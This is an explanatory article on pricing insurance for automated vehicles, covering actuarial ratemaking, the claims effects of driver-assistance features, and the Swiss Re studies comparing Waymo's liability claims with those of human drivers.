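# Insuring self-driving cars by the crash record of the driving system

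## How car insurance is priced, and what changes when software drives

A car insurance customer pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises to cover the cost of crashes and certain other losses over a set period. The insurer must set the premium before it knows what the claims will cost, so it bases the premium on whatever predicts them. For private cars, the usual predictors are facts about the driver, such as age, past accidents and home address. An automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions with no human supervising, replaces that driver and builds up its own record. Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, passed 200 million rider-only miles (miles with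 no human in the driver's seat) in February 2026. An insurer could in principle base premiums directly on that record, per mile, by place and by software version.

### What a policy pays for

A car policy combines several kinds of cover, described in *Auto Insurance* (2023) by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Bodily injury liability pays for other people's injuries when the insured driver is at fault, and property damage liability pays for damage to their property. Most states require a minimum amount of liability cover. Collision cover pays for damage to the driver's own car after it hits another vehicle or an object. Comprehensive cover pays for most other damage to the car, such as from fire, weather or theft. Uninsured motorist cover pays a driver injured by someone without insurance.

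Liability claims depend on who was at fault, while other car insurance claims mostly do not, so replacing a human driver with software matters far more for liability coverage than for the rest of the policy.

### From claims to a premium

Actuaries begin with exposure, the amount of risk insured. For private cars the usual unit is the car-year, one car insured for one year. Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplied together they give the pure premium, the expected claim cost per unit of exposure:

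pure premium = (claims ÷ exposure) × (losses ÷ claims) = losses ÷ exposure

As a hypothetical example, if a typical driver makes 0.05 claims a year, or one every twenty years, and the average claim costs $6,000, the pure premium is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300. *Auto insurance*, a page from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives a real figure of the same kind, an average collision loss of $604 per insured vehicle year.

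The $300 covers only claims. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), the Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook, bases ratemaking on one equation: premium equals losses, plus the cost of settling claims, plus the insurer's other expenses, plus profit. Its worked example also starts from $300, but that figure includes the cost of settling claims. The example adds $25 for fixed expenses, such as the cost of issuing the policy. It then sets aside 25% of the premium for expenses that grow with it, mainly commissions, and 10% for profit. The remaining 65% must cover $325, so the premium is $325 ÷ 0.65 = $500.

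Past claims matter for pricing only to the extent that they help predict claims in the next period. Actuaries adjust them for inflation, new laws and changes in the mix of customers. These adjustments are manageable with human drivers because, as Jang points out, the driving population changes only gradually.

### Why the price depends on the driver

An insurer sets a base rate for one kind of customer and adjusts it for other customers by multiplying it by rating factors, which are numbers attached to characteristics that predict claims. If young drivers cost 1.8 times as much as the base driver, their pure premium is $540 instead of $300. With the same expenses and profit, their premium is ($540 + $25) ÷ 0.65, or about $869.

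Most of the main factors on the NAIC list describe a person: age, gender, marital status, driving experience, driving record, past claims, credit history and previous insurance. The rest are location, the type and use of the vehicle, the miles driven and the coverage chosen.

The evidence for age is strong. Per mile driven, drivers aged 16 to 19 have just over three times the fatal crash rate of drivers aged 20 and over, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024 Teenagers*. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Teen Driving Crashes in Wisconsin* shows the same pattern for crashes of every severity. Teenagers held 4.3% of the state's licenses in 2025 but made up about 11.2% of drivers in crashes. These figures include drivers who were not at fault, and they probably understate teenagers' risk per mile because teenagers drive less than most adults.

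A driving record consists of past accidents and traffic violations, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Automobile Insurance Rates*. It predicts claims because driving habits persist. Territory matters because crashes are more likely on crowded roads, and mileage matters because each additional mile adds to the chance of a crash. The vehicle's model affects both how often owners claim and how much repairs cost. IIHS's *Insurance losses by make and model* compares hundreds of models with the average under six kinds of cover. Many insurers use these data to adjust the base rate for collision cover, according to NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A rating of 122 means collision losses are 22% worse than average.

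Competition forces insurers to price for differences in claim costs once one of them has found those differences. Werner and Modlin imagine two insurers, each with 25,000 customers who cost $230 a year to insure and 25,000 who cost $130. One charges each group its own cost, while the other charges everybody $180. If one customer in ten shops around each year, the high-cost shoppers move to the flat-price insurer and the low-cost shoppers move to its competitor. The flat-price insurer loses $250,000 in the first year. By the fifth, it charges $197.20 and still loses money. An insurer that charged software-driven and human-driven cars the same price would face this problem, called adverse selection, if their claim costs differed and a competitor knew it.

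Few people doubt that mileage predicts claims, but insurers have preferred to count car-years because owners are bad at estimating how far they will drive and have a reason to guess low. With telematics, a device in the car or a phone app reports the miles driven, the time of day and the hard stops, and the insurer adjusts the price to match. Drivers who expect a lower price volunteer for these programs and the rest stay out, which Werner and Modlin call self-selection, so the data are poor for distinguishing good drivers from bad ones. Even so, telematics has already made part of the price depend on how the car moves instead of who the driver is.

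### Which cars count as driving themselves

How much the driver still matters depends on how much of the driving the software does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels. The main division, shown in its chart for the public (SAE, 2022), is between Levels 2 and 3. The person in the driver's seat is driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with feet off the pedals, but not at Levels 3 to 5.

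| Level | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human, with warnings or momentary help | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The human, with help on steering or speed | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The human, with help on both at once | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | The system, until it asks the human to take over | Traffic jam chauffeur |
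| 4 | The system, within set conditions, with no need for a human to take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | The system, everywhere and in all conditions | None on the chart beyond a Level 4 feature without limits |

Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs here despite its name, because a human remains responsible for the driving. Automated driving systems start at Level 3. The standard's definition, quoted in ANSI (2018), requires such a system to perform the entire driving task "on a sustained basis", but the system need not do so everywhere. Each system has operating conditions, which are the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather it is designed for. Engineers call these its "operational design domain". For example, a feature may handle only freeway traffic jams, or only a single neighborhood in good weather.

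Those two examples come from Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, which also explains that the levels describe features, not vehicles. A car with a Level 3 feature is an ordinary human-driven car whenever the feature is off. An insurer therefore learns little from knowing that a car has the feature unless it also knows how many miles the feature drove.

Some actuaries draw the line between driver assistance and autonomous driving in a different place from SAE. Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, group Level 3 with driver assistance, reasoning that the law still holds a human operator responsible, and count only Levels 4 and 5 as truly autonomous. Mudge and Kornhauser (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Systems Outlook 2021 Update*, written for the Society of Actuaries, complain that the levels contain so much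 fine print that only engineers can understand them. They want every description of a feature to start with where and when it works. They argue that the safety of a feature that needs an attentive human depends on that person's attention, and that nobody can forecast misuse unless the car enforces attention.

This seems right, and it explains why the boundary matters for pricing. Below Level 3, an insurer prices a person and a machine together, and can do little more than adjust the person's rate, for instance with a discount for automatic braking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) treats crash avoidance at Levels 3 to 5 as part of the driving system, so the system's crash record already reflects the value of the braking and there is no separate feature to discount.

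### When one system drives every car

If the two drivers with pure premiums of $300 and $540 each owned an identical car that the same Level 4 system drove on every trip, the younger owner's inexperience could no longer cause a crash. Werner and Modlin write that a rating factor "may not be useful" if expected costs do not differ between its levels. Age, driving record and years of experience would all fail this test. Law professor Robert Peterson made the same point in Insurance Journal's *Actuaries Grapple with Insurance Questions on Self-Driving Cars*, published when Google was promising a fully automated car by 2017. He noted that California requires insurers to use some of these factors.

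The owner's life still affects the price, but only through how far the car goes and where. The natural unit of exposure is therefore the mile. If the driver with the $300 pure premium covers 12,000 miles a year, the pure premium is 2.5 cents a mile and the claim frequency is about 4.2 per million miles. Insurers can compare a driving system with any human driver by the mile, and the system can log its own miles, so nobody has to guess them.

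The next factor is location, described in much more detail than a home address provides. A robotaxi's risk depends on the streets where it carries passengers. Jang proposes to describe where and when it operates using the mix of main and local roads, the density of intersections, the share of intersections with signals, the hours of operation, and the proportion of those hours with rain or fog.

Human drivers have no real equivalent of a software version. As Divine (2020) observes in *Checking the Odometer on AVs*, a manufacturer can alter a whole fleet with an overnight update, whereas a population of drivers does not change its habits that quickly. Jang treats each release as a sudden change in the insured risk, and allows that a version may do better in one city than in another. Software that learned mostly in Phoenix, for example, might struggle at first with San Francisco's denser intersections.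 Maintenance also affects the risk. Otuteye and colleagues count sensor malfunction and software failure among the new causes of crashes, and expect the company behind the fleet to be responsible for upkeep as well as driving.

Miles and software version do well on most of the usual tests of a rating factor. They are objective, inexpensive to verify and obviously connected with crashes. The public has never accepted that credit history has such a connection, however well it predicts claims. But miles and software version do badly on stability. Werner and Modlin want the cost differences behind a factor to hold fairly steady from year to year, and developers revise driving software to change its behavior. By the time a version has collected enough claims for an excellent estimate, it may no longer run on any car. An insurer can pool several versions instead, but then it has to assume that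 they are much alike.

When a claims record is limited, actuaries use credibility, which the American Academy of Actuaries' *Credibility* defines as the "predictive value" that an actuary attaches to a set of data. It is expressed as a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a new driving system has had 2 claims per million miles, but has driven few miles, and the wider average is 4. An actuary who gives the system's own record a weight of 0.3 expects 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4 claims per million miles. As the system drives more miles, the weight rises and the estimate moves toward the system's own rate. A fleet with no claims after a short trial therefore still pays for expected claims. Systems with lower claim rates also need more miles to show how low those rates are.

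Insurers can predict their total claims fairly well because one customer's crash is mostly unrelated to another's. Crashes are more closely linked in a fleet that runs on one system, and driving more miles does not solve this problem. Otuteye and colleagues remark that "there is only one driver at play", so a flaw in how the software reads a certain kind of junction is present in every car that approaches one. Divine adds the extreme case of a mass hack or a system-wide failure, for which insurers have no history, and expects them to build in a margin or pay reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) to take the risk. Either way, premiums would fall more slowly than claims.

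Some claims would not fall at all. Theft and hail damage don't depend on who is driving, and no driver, human or software, can do much about being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Suppose crash claims cost $300 a year, and theft and weather claims another $100. A system that prevented 80% of the crash claims would cut the total from $400 to $160, a fall of 60%. As the system's driving improves, claims unrelated to its driving make up a larger share of the remaining price.

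To price a driving system, an insurer has to decide what to measure and what to compare it with. A crash report may record an event regardless of who was to blame, while a liability claim exists only once somebody demands money from the party they hold responsible, so the same fleet can have quite different crash and claim records. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets needs a human benchmark (the crash or claim rate of human drivers) from the same streets, because a national average includes much driving that the robotaxi never does.

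Drivers' liability insurance now covers most crash losses, because driver behavior plays a part in more than 90 percent of crashes. Mudge and Kornhauser expect liability to move back toward manufacturers as software takes over the driving, and think manufacturers may have to accept it to win customers. If they do, the company that built the system will pay most of the per-mile price for its crashes, and the owner's policy will shrink to cover mainly theft, hail and any miles the owner still drives.

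## Pricing by safety feature: automatic braking and driver assistance

Insurers already adjust prices for software that helps a human drive. The most important example is automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash looks imminent. An insurer can give a discount for a specific feature or give each vehicle model its own rating factor, fitted to that model's past claims.

Discounts suit optional equipment, which can vary between cars of the same model. In March 2019 ISO, which writes standard rating rules for American insurers, introduced a rule and a set of factors for driver assistance in private car insurance, according to Celent's *The Road to ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems). A model factor is based on the model's claims, so the insurer doesn't need to know its features. If automatic braking is standard on a model and reduces its owners' claims, the model's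 factor falls as the claims data come in. An insurer that also gave a discount for the braking would count the same benefit twice. However, the model factor also reflects everything else about the model that affects claims, including the kind of people who buy it.

Under either method, the driver still matters more than the car's safety features. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, analyzes insurers' claims data. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) includes both driver characteristics and safety features in one statistical model of collision claims. Other things being equal, drivers under 25 made 30% more claims than drivers in their thirties, and single drivers made 20% more than married ones. The most basic automatic braking reduced claims by 2.6%, and the fullest set of features reduced them by 17%.

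These effects multiply. A single driver under 25 has about 1.30 × 1.20 = 1.56 times the collision claims of a married driver in their thirties. The fullest set of features multiplies claims by 0.83, so the young driver in the best-equipped Mazda still has about 1.29 times the claims of the older one in a Mazda with no features. Claims also varied widely by model. The 2023 two-wheel-drive Mazda 3 sedan had 34% more collision claims than the 2022 four-wheel-drive CX-5, even after HLDI allowed for the driver's age, sex and marital status.

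### Claims with and without the features

For this study, Mazda gave HLDI the identification numbers of cars with each feature, and HLDI compared their claims with those of Mazdas that had none. The data covered 11.3 million insured vehicle years. HLDI controlled for the model, model year, calendar year, state, local traffic density, deductible and driver's characteristics. Mazda sells most of the features in packages, so HLDI mostly had to measure whole packages. The table shows four of the six. HLDI calls the pure premium "overall losses".

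| Equipment (each row adds to the one above) | Collision claims | Property damage liability claims | Collision losses | Property damage liability losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front automatic braking and collision warning | −3% | −13% | About 0 | −10% |
| Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and prevention, automatic high beams | −5% | −19% | −3% | −21% |
| Braking for pedestrians | −16% | −30% | −14%* | −33% |
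| Fatigue alert and rear automatic braking | −17% | −39% | −11%* | −37% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Automatic braking reduces liability claims much more than collision claims because it mainly stops a car from hitting the one in front, and the driver behind is usually at fault in those crashes. Collision cover also pays when a car leaves the road or hits a post. Injury claims against the driver fell too, by 9% with the most basic package.

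The lower rows overstate the effect of each added feature, because Mazda was improving its braking at the same time. They are also less certain because braking for pedestrians became standard in 2019, leaving few new Mazdas without it for comparison. The 16% fall in collision claims could be anywhere from about 7% to 25%.

Cars that displayed speed limits and other traffic signs to the driver had 6% more property damage liability claims, a statistically significant increase. Showing drivers the speed limit is unlikely to cause crashes. HLDI notes that many Mazda drivers silence the speeding alert, which could explain a lack of benefit but not an increase. More likely, people who buy the feature differ from those who don't in ways that age and marital status don't capture. HLDI acknowledges this limitation for the optional features it studies in general.

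### Half as many rear-end crashes

Police reports show a much larger benefit because they let researchers pick out the crashes that automatic braking is meant to prevent. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. The study came from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a data-sharing project between carmakers and NHTSA. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models. Automatic braking for pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

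PARTS did not know how far the cars had driven, so as a stand-in for exposure it counted how often other vehicles hit them from behind, which their own front braking should not affect. If cars without automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and equipped cars do so 51 times, the reduction is 49%. The method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic braking made a car more likely to be hit from behind.

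A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found 55% fewer rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 42% fewer with serious or fatal ones. The most severe crashes more often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which automatic braking may not be able to handle.

The 13% fall in Mazda's liability claims is a better guide to pricing than PARTS's 49%. An insurer that cut its premiums by 49% would soon lose money, because police never see many of the crashes that insurers pay for. Low-speed incidents in parking lots make up the bulk of claims, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), and front automatic braking does little to stop a driver from reversing into another car.

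### Fewer crashes, bigger repair bills

Driver assistance relies on cameras and radar, often mounted where a crash will damage them. A repair shop then has to replace the sensors and often calibrate them, which means adjusting them until they measure correctly. This work makes each crash more expensive to repair, which can cancel out the savings from having fewer crashes.

Suppose a car without driver assistance has 0.05 collision claims a year at an average of $6,000, for a pure premium of $300. Driver assistance cuts claim frequency by 20%, to 0.04, and raises the average repair bill by 25%, to $7,500:

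0.04 × $7,500 = $300

The owner now crashes once every 25 years instead of once every 20, but the pure premium has not changed. If claim frequency falls by a fraction f, a rise in severity of f ÷ (1 − f) cancels out the fall. With Mazda's basic package, collision claims are 3% less frequent but cost about 4% more each, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

Matt Moore, who runs insurance operations at IIHS and HLDI, reports the newest figures in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* (2026). They come from an HLDI comparison of otherwise identical 2017–22 vehicles with and without a package of driver assistance features.

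| Cover | Claim frequency | Claim severity | Overall losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | About −10% | About +10% | About −5% |
| Property damage liability | Almost −40% | +15% | Almost −30% |

(The percentages are rounded, so they do not multiply exactly.)

In the severity column, liability cover rose more than collision cover, even though it pays to repair the other driver's car, which is no more likely than usual to have expensive sensors. Moore explains that driver assistance prevents many minor, low-speed crashes. A larger share of the remaining claims are for serious crashes, so the average claim rises even if no repair costs more. Sensors therefore account for only part of the higher severity under collision cover.

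By contrast, a data scientist at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells insurers data on car features, told the trade magazine F&I and Showroom that severity was lower in equipped cars under every type of cover, and guessed that these cars hit others with less force. In the HLDI results, liability severity rose with some Mazda packages and fell slightly with others. An insurer is safer working from overall losses, which reflect both how often claims occur and how much they cost.

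Pricing by safety feature also requires separating the features' effect on repair costs from other causes. Repair prices in the United States have risen more than 40% since 2020, and Moore also blames larger vehicles, sophisticated headlights and complex engines. The median collision claim for a Mazda rose from $1,767 in 2014 to $4,750 in 2024.

### Steering as well as braking

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with steering that keeps the car centered in its lane. This is Level 2, so the human is still driving, but the software handles more of the task than in any other kind of driver assistance. If automating more of the driving reduced claims in itself, these cars should have fewer claims.

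IIHS (2024) describes HLDI studies of two makers' cars. Automatic braking and collision warning cut liability claims by 8% for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues, and Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, added no further reduction. For 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, braking and warning cut claims by 13%, or by 25% when the car also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation added no statistically significant benefit. An earlier HLDI bulletin, based on less data, estimated that ProPILOT Assist cut liability claims by 12%, but the estimate was not statistically significant and later data did not support it.

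Claims data do not record the type of road or whether the system was on, so a benefit on freeways could be hidden among thousands of parking lot claims. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police reports on the same Nissans and BMWs. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues with only automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system and its steering often does not work. It was largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

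The headlights show how a feature factor can go wrong. An insurer with only the first set of numbers might have given a discount for the steering software when the headlights accounted for some of the benefit. BMW's cars posed a similar problem because those with partial automation also had a better version of automatic braking.

The PARTS injury study had similar findings. Cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping had 5% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road, and cars that also had lane centering had 4% fewer. Even a perfect system would have limited value to an insurer if it worked only on interstates. Moore (2025) calculated in *ADAS and Automated Driving*, a talk to US insurance regulators, that such a system could address only 6% of crashes and 7% of deaths.

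The Nissans and BMWs were five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. Neither study covered Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for which some insurers now offer discounts.

### Finding out what a car has

An insurer can give a discount for a feature only if it knows the car has it. Many insurers use a shortened version of the 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), but the first ten characters do not show the trim level or the installed equipment (S&P Global, 2025). An SUV built for a rental or company fleet may lack features that the retail version has. HLDI could not determine which optional features a Mazda had even from the full VIN, so it needed Mazda's list.

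Insurers can't reliably guess which safety features a car has because there are too many combinations. Americans bought more than 600,000 distinct vehicle configurations in a single year, according to a JD Power report described in Araullo's *Car insurance pricing models can't keep up with today's vehicles*. The Ford F-150 pickup alone comes in more than 100,000 configurations. Asking owners is not much better, since they often don't know which features their cars have. Verisk, which owns ISO, and LexisNexis now sell insurers lists of features matched to individual VINs. Verisk's *Decoding granular vehicle details from the VIN* offers factory build records for "many vehicles", but not all.

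Even when the list of a car's features is correct, the names can be ambiguous. Mazda has used "Advanced Smart City Brake Support" both for braking that detects pedestrians and for braking that does not. Performance also differs between makers, so a single discount for "automatic braking" would reward better and worse systems equally. Ten small SUVs from 2023 all earned the top grade in IIHS's original test of automatic braking, at 12 and 25 mph, but their grades ranged from good to poor in a harder test at up to 43 mph.

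Drivers switching features off matters less than one might expect, at least for braking. Moore reports that researchers who checked cars at dealerships found front crash prevention on in 93% of them. The share of cars with lane departure systems on rose from 51% in a 2018 study to 87% in a 2024 study. Switching a feature off makes it look less effective than it is, but this doesn't bias the price if future customers switch it off about as often. Partial automation is harder to price because drivers turn it on for some trips and not for others.

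### Rating a device and rating a driver

The rating factor for a safety feature reflects its average effect across many drivers. PARTS found that automatic braking prevented a smaller share of crashes for older drivers, for men, in bad weather and in fleet vehicles, so a discount based on the average is too large for some customers and too small for others. As these features spread, they also lower the claim rate of human drivers, which is why the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with human drivers of newer cars as well as with human drivers overall.

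For an automated driving system, the pricing factor describes the driver, so it replaces the human driver's rate instead of discounting it. An update to the system can change that factor without changing the car's VIN or equipment, so a list of factory-installed features would not show the change.

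## Swiss Re's comparison of Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers

To replace the human driver's rate with a rate for the driving system, an insurer must know how often the system causes claims. The most direct public evidence comes from two studies of Waymo's driverless taxis by Waymo and Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers. When the two companies started working together, Waymo (2022) warned that ordinary actuarial analysis would not work well because there were so few past crashes to analyze.

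*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) counted the liability claims from Waymo's first 3.8 million rider-only miles, in San Francisco and Phoenix. A second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), extended the count to 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Over that distance, Waymo had about a tenth of the claims expected from human drivers.

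### Turning car-years into a human benchmark

Swiss Re's data measure exposure in car-years, while Waymo's are in miles. The 2023 study converted one to the other in four steps:

1. The researchers took liability claims on private cars from 2016 to 2021, using only cars registered to addresses in the zip codes where Waymo operates.
2. They estimated how far the average car travels in a year, for each region and year, from government traffic counts and vehicle registrations.
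3. They divided claims by miles to get one claim frequency for San Francisco and another for Phoenix.
4. They averaged the two frequencies in proportion to Waymo's own miles in each city.

Suppose the average car in one city has 0.04 property damage claims a year and travels 12,000 miles, which makes about 3.3 claims per million miles. In a second city the rate is 5 per million miles. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles in the first city and 30% in the second, the benchmark is 0.7 × 3.3 + 0.3 × 5, or about 3.8. Without this weighting, a fleet could seem to drive better just by moving to a city with a lower claim rate.

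The 2023 benchmark draws on over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of driving, so its random error is tiny. Its weak point is the mileage, because Di Lillo and colleagues had to estimate how far insured drivers travel. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, object that this estimate may be inaccurate. Di Lillo and colleagues made two estimates, one from statewide traffic and one from urban traffic. They used the statewide figure because it gave more miles per car and therefore a lower human claim rate, which was harder for Waymo to beat.

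The data also show where a car's owner lives but not where the car crashed. As a result, the benchmark includes freeway driving, which Waymo's service largely did not include at the time. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so this too probably made the benchmark harder to beat. Di Lillo and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They argue that most claims arise close to home and that insurers already set an area's prices using its residents' claims.

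The researchers chose private cars for the comparison partly because their owners are the people most likely to ride with Waymo instead of driving. That choice makes sense for judging whether robotaxis make the roads safer, but the insurer of a taxi fleet would also want a comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who spend their working hours on the same busy streets.

The 2024 study based its benchmark for human drivers on over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. For Waymo's mix of cities, the benchmark is about 3.1 property damage claims and 1.0 bodily injury claims per million miles. The researchers added another benchmark for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more driver assistance, because Waymo could beat the average for all cars partly by having newer equipment.

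### The first 3.8 million miles

The 2023 study also covered miles that Waymo's cars had driven with a person at the wheel. On some, trained staff did all the driving, and on others, the system drove while a staff member watched, ready to take over.

| Who was driving | Miles | Property damage claims per million miles (human benchmark) | Bodily injury claims per million miles (human benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
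| Waymo staff | 14.4 million | 2.22 (3.34) | 0.55 (1.01)* |
| The system, with staff watching | 35.2 million | 0.17 (3.17) | 0.09 (1.09) |
| The system alone | 3.9 million | 0.78 (3.26) | 0 (1.11) |

\* Not statistically significant.

The benchmarks differ between rows because Waymo split its miles between the two cities differently in each kind of driving.

Waymo's system had no bodily injury claims in the miles it had driven, and Waymo (2023) announced that it had "completely eliminated" them. Human drivers would have had only about four over the same distance. The study's 95% confidence interval for the system's injury claim rate ran from 0 to 0.95 per million miles, so the real reduction could have been as small as 14%. The system had three property damage claims where about 13 were expected, a reduction of 76%, but the real reduction could have been anywhere from 30% to 95%.

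The result for supervised miles was firmer because there were nine times as many of them as driverless miles. But supervised miles measure the system and a trained human together, so an insurer should not use them to price a driverless car. The researchers counted a crash as supervised if the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the human's own maneuver might have caused it. This rule keeps a last-second takeover from hiding the system's mistakes, but it can't measure how many crashes the human prevented.

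### Nine claims and two claims

By 2024, there were enough rider-only miles to judge the system without a human driver. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property damage claims for the system, where human drivers would have had 78, and two bodily injury claims, where they would have had 26.

| Claims | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
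|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage, all cars | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury, all cars | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Property damage, 2018–21 models | 9 | About 64 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Bodily injury, 2018–21 models | 2 | About 20 | 90% | 64% to 99% |

The expected counts for newer cars, derived from the published percentages, imply that these cars have roughly a fifth fewer liability claims per mile than cars in general. Safety features probably explain part of this difference, but people who own newer cars may also drive differently.

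The intervals in the table come from the exact Poisson method, which the researchers had used for Waymo's claims in 2023. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number of events when they happen independently at a steady average rate. A fleet that averages four injury claims per 25.3 million miles will sometimes have two and sometimes six, so a count of two is compatible with a range of averages.

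The upper end of the range is the average at which a count of two or fewer would be a 2.5% fluke. For an average of m, the chance of two or fewer claims is

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

The upper end of the range is about 7.2, the average at which the chance of two or fewer claims is 2.5%. The lower end is about 0.24, the average at which the chance of two or more claims is 2.5%. Dividing both by the 26 expected claims gives 1% to 28% of the human rate, a reduction of 72% to 99%. For nine property damage claims, the range is 4.1 to 17.1 claims, or 5% to 22% of the human rate.

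These intervals treat the benchmark as exact, although it depends on estimated mileage. Only a very large error in that estimate would change the main finding. Human drivers would need to have driven 3.6 times as far as estimated for the injury benchmark to fall to 7.2 claims, the top of Waymo's range. The system clearly had fewer claims than human drivers against either benchmark.

But an insurer needs to know how many claims to expect, and Waymo's two injury claims give only a very rough estimate. A reduction of 72% to 99% corresponds to a wide range of claim counts, with the top, 7.2 claims, 30 times the bottom. An insurer that priced for a 99% reduction when the true figure was 72% would collect about a thirtieth of what it needed to pay injury claims. A third injury claim would have raised Waymo's observed claim rate by half but lowered the reported reduction only from 92% to 88%.

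### Why claims suit pricing better than crash counts

Waymo's crash record includes crashes that other drivers caused, but its liability insurer does not normally pay for those. Di Lillo and colleagues counted only claims that had been paid or probably would be. They treated payment as a sign that the insured party was at least partly responsible for the crash. An insurance adjuster decides each party's share of the responsibility, which is not the same as a court's finding of legal fault.

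Differences in reporting also affect insurance claims less than crash reports. Companies that test automated driving have to report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't report small crashes to the police, so comparisons based on crash reports need adjustments that comparisons based on claims mostly don't. However, some human drivers pay for minor repairs themselves to keep their premiums down, which would lower the human benchmark and make Waymo's reduction look slightly smaller than it is.

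The study's counts of injury claims and property damage claims can't be added together to get the number of crashes. A crash that injures someone and damages their car can lead to one claim of each kind, and the study counted it under both.

Liability claims also leave out damage to the robotaxi itself, so an insurer selling collision cover would need separate data.

### The missing half of the pure premium

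Both studies report how often claims were made but not how large they were. The 2023 study also did not separate minor injuries from serious ones, because claims data record the cost of an injury but not its seriousness. The studies therefore do not show that Waymo's liability cover should cost 90% less than a human driver's.

If human drivers' injury claims averaged $25,000, the 26 expected claims would cost $650,000. Waymo's two claims would cost $50,000 at the same average, but a single settlement of $650,000 would eliminate the saving. Some insurers worry about this. In Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026), a leading underwriter warns that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in American courts.

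Waymo's average claim could also be lower than a human driver's, because its cars drove mostly on city streets, where speeds are lower than on freeways, and its system does not drive drunk or fall asleep. The cost of Waymo's two injury claims is not public, and two claims would be far too few to show whether its average is higher or lower.

### Claims that arrive late

When Waymo announced the 2024 results, both injury claims were still open, so nobody knew what they would cost or whether Waymo would have to pay. More claims could also arrive from past crashes. Someone with a sore neck may not see a doctor for weeks or hire a lawyer for months, and people in California and Arizona generally have two years to sue. Actuaries call this later growth in claims "development", and they increase recent counts to allow for it. If insurers had typically received 70% of injury claims by a given date,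 actuaries would adjust two reported claims to 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9.

Claims development matters more for Waymo than for the human benchmark. The claims in the 2023 benchmark came from 2016 to 2021, so most had years to appear. Waymo drove about 85% of its 25.3 million rider-only miles after August 1, 2023, the cutoff for the first study, and published the second study less than 17 months after that date.

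In 2023, Di Lillo and colleagues accepted that more claims could still emerge, but thought late ones less likely for Waymo because it learns of a crash quickly, while an insurer may have to wait for a customer to report one. This is a good answer for unreported crashes but a less convincing one for injuries, because sensors can record an impact but can't show whether the other driver will later file a claim.

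Late claims would probably not change the overall conclusion. If the injury count doubled to four, the reduction would still be 85%, but Waymo's expected injury cost per mile would also double.

### How a fleet handles its own claims

A private driver usually hands a claim to an insurer, which decides whether to pay. The operator of a large fleet often pays its smaller claims itself and may have different reasons to settle or fight. It might pay a doubtful claim quickly to avoid bad publicity, or use video from its cars to defeat a claim that an ordinary driver would lose. Either would change its claim count without any change in how its cars drive. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, who co-wrote both studies, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because companies pay them for many reasons besides responsibility. She still called them "a very, very good metric".

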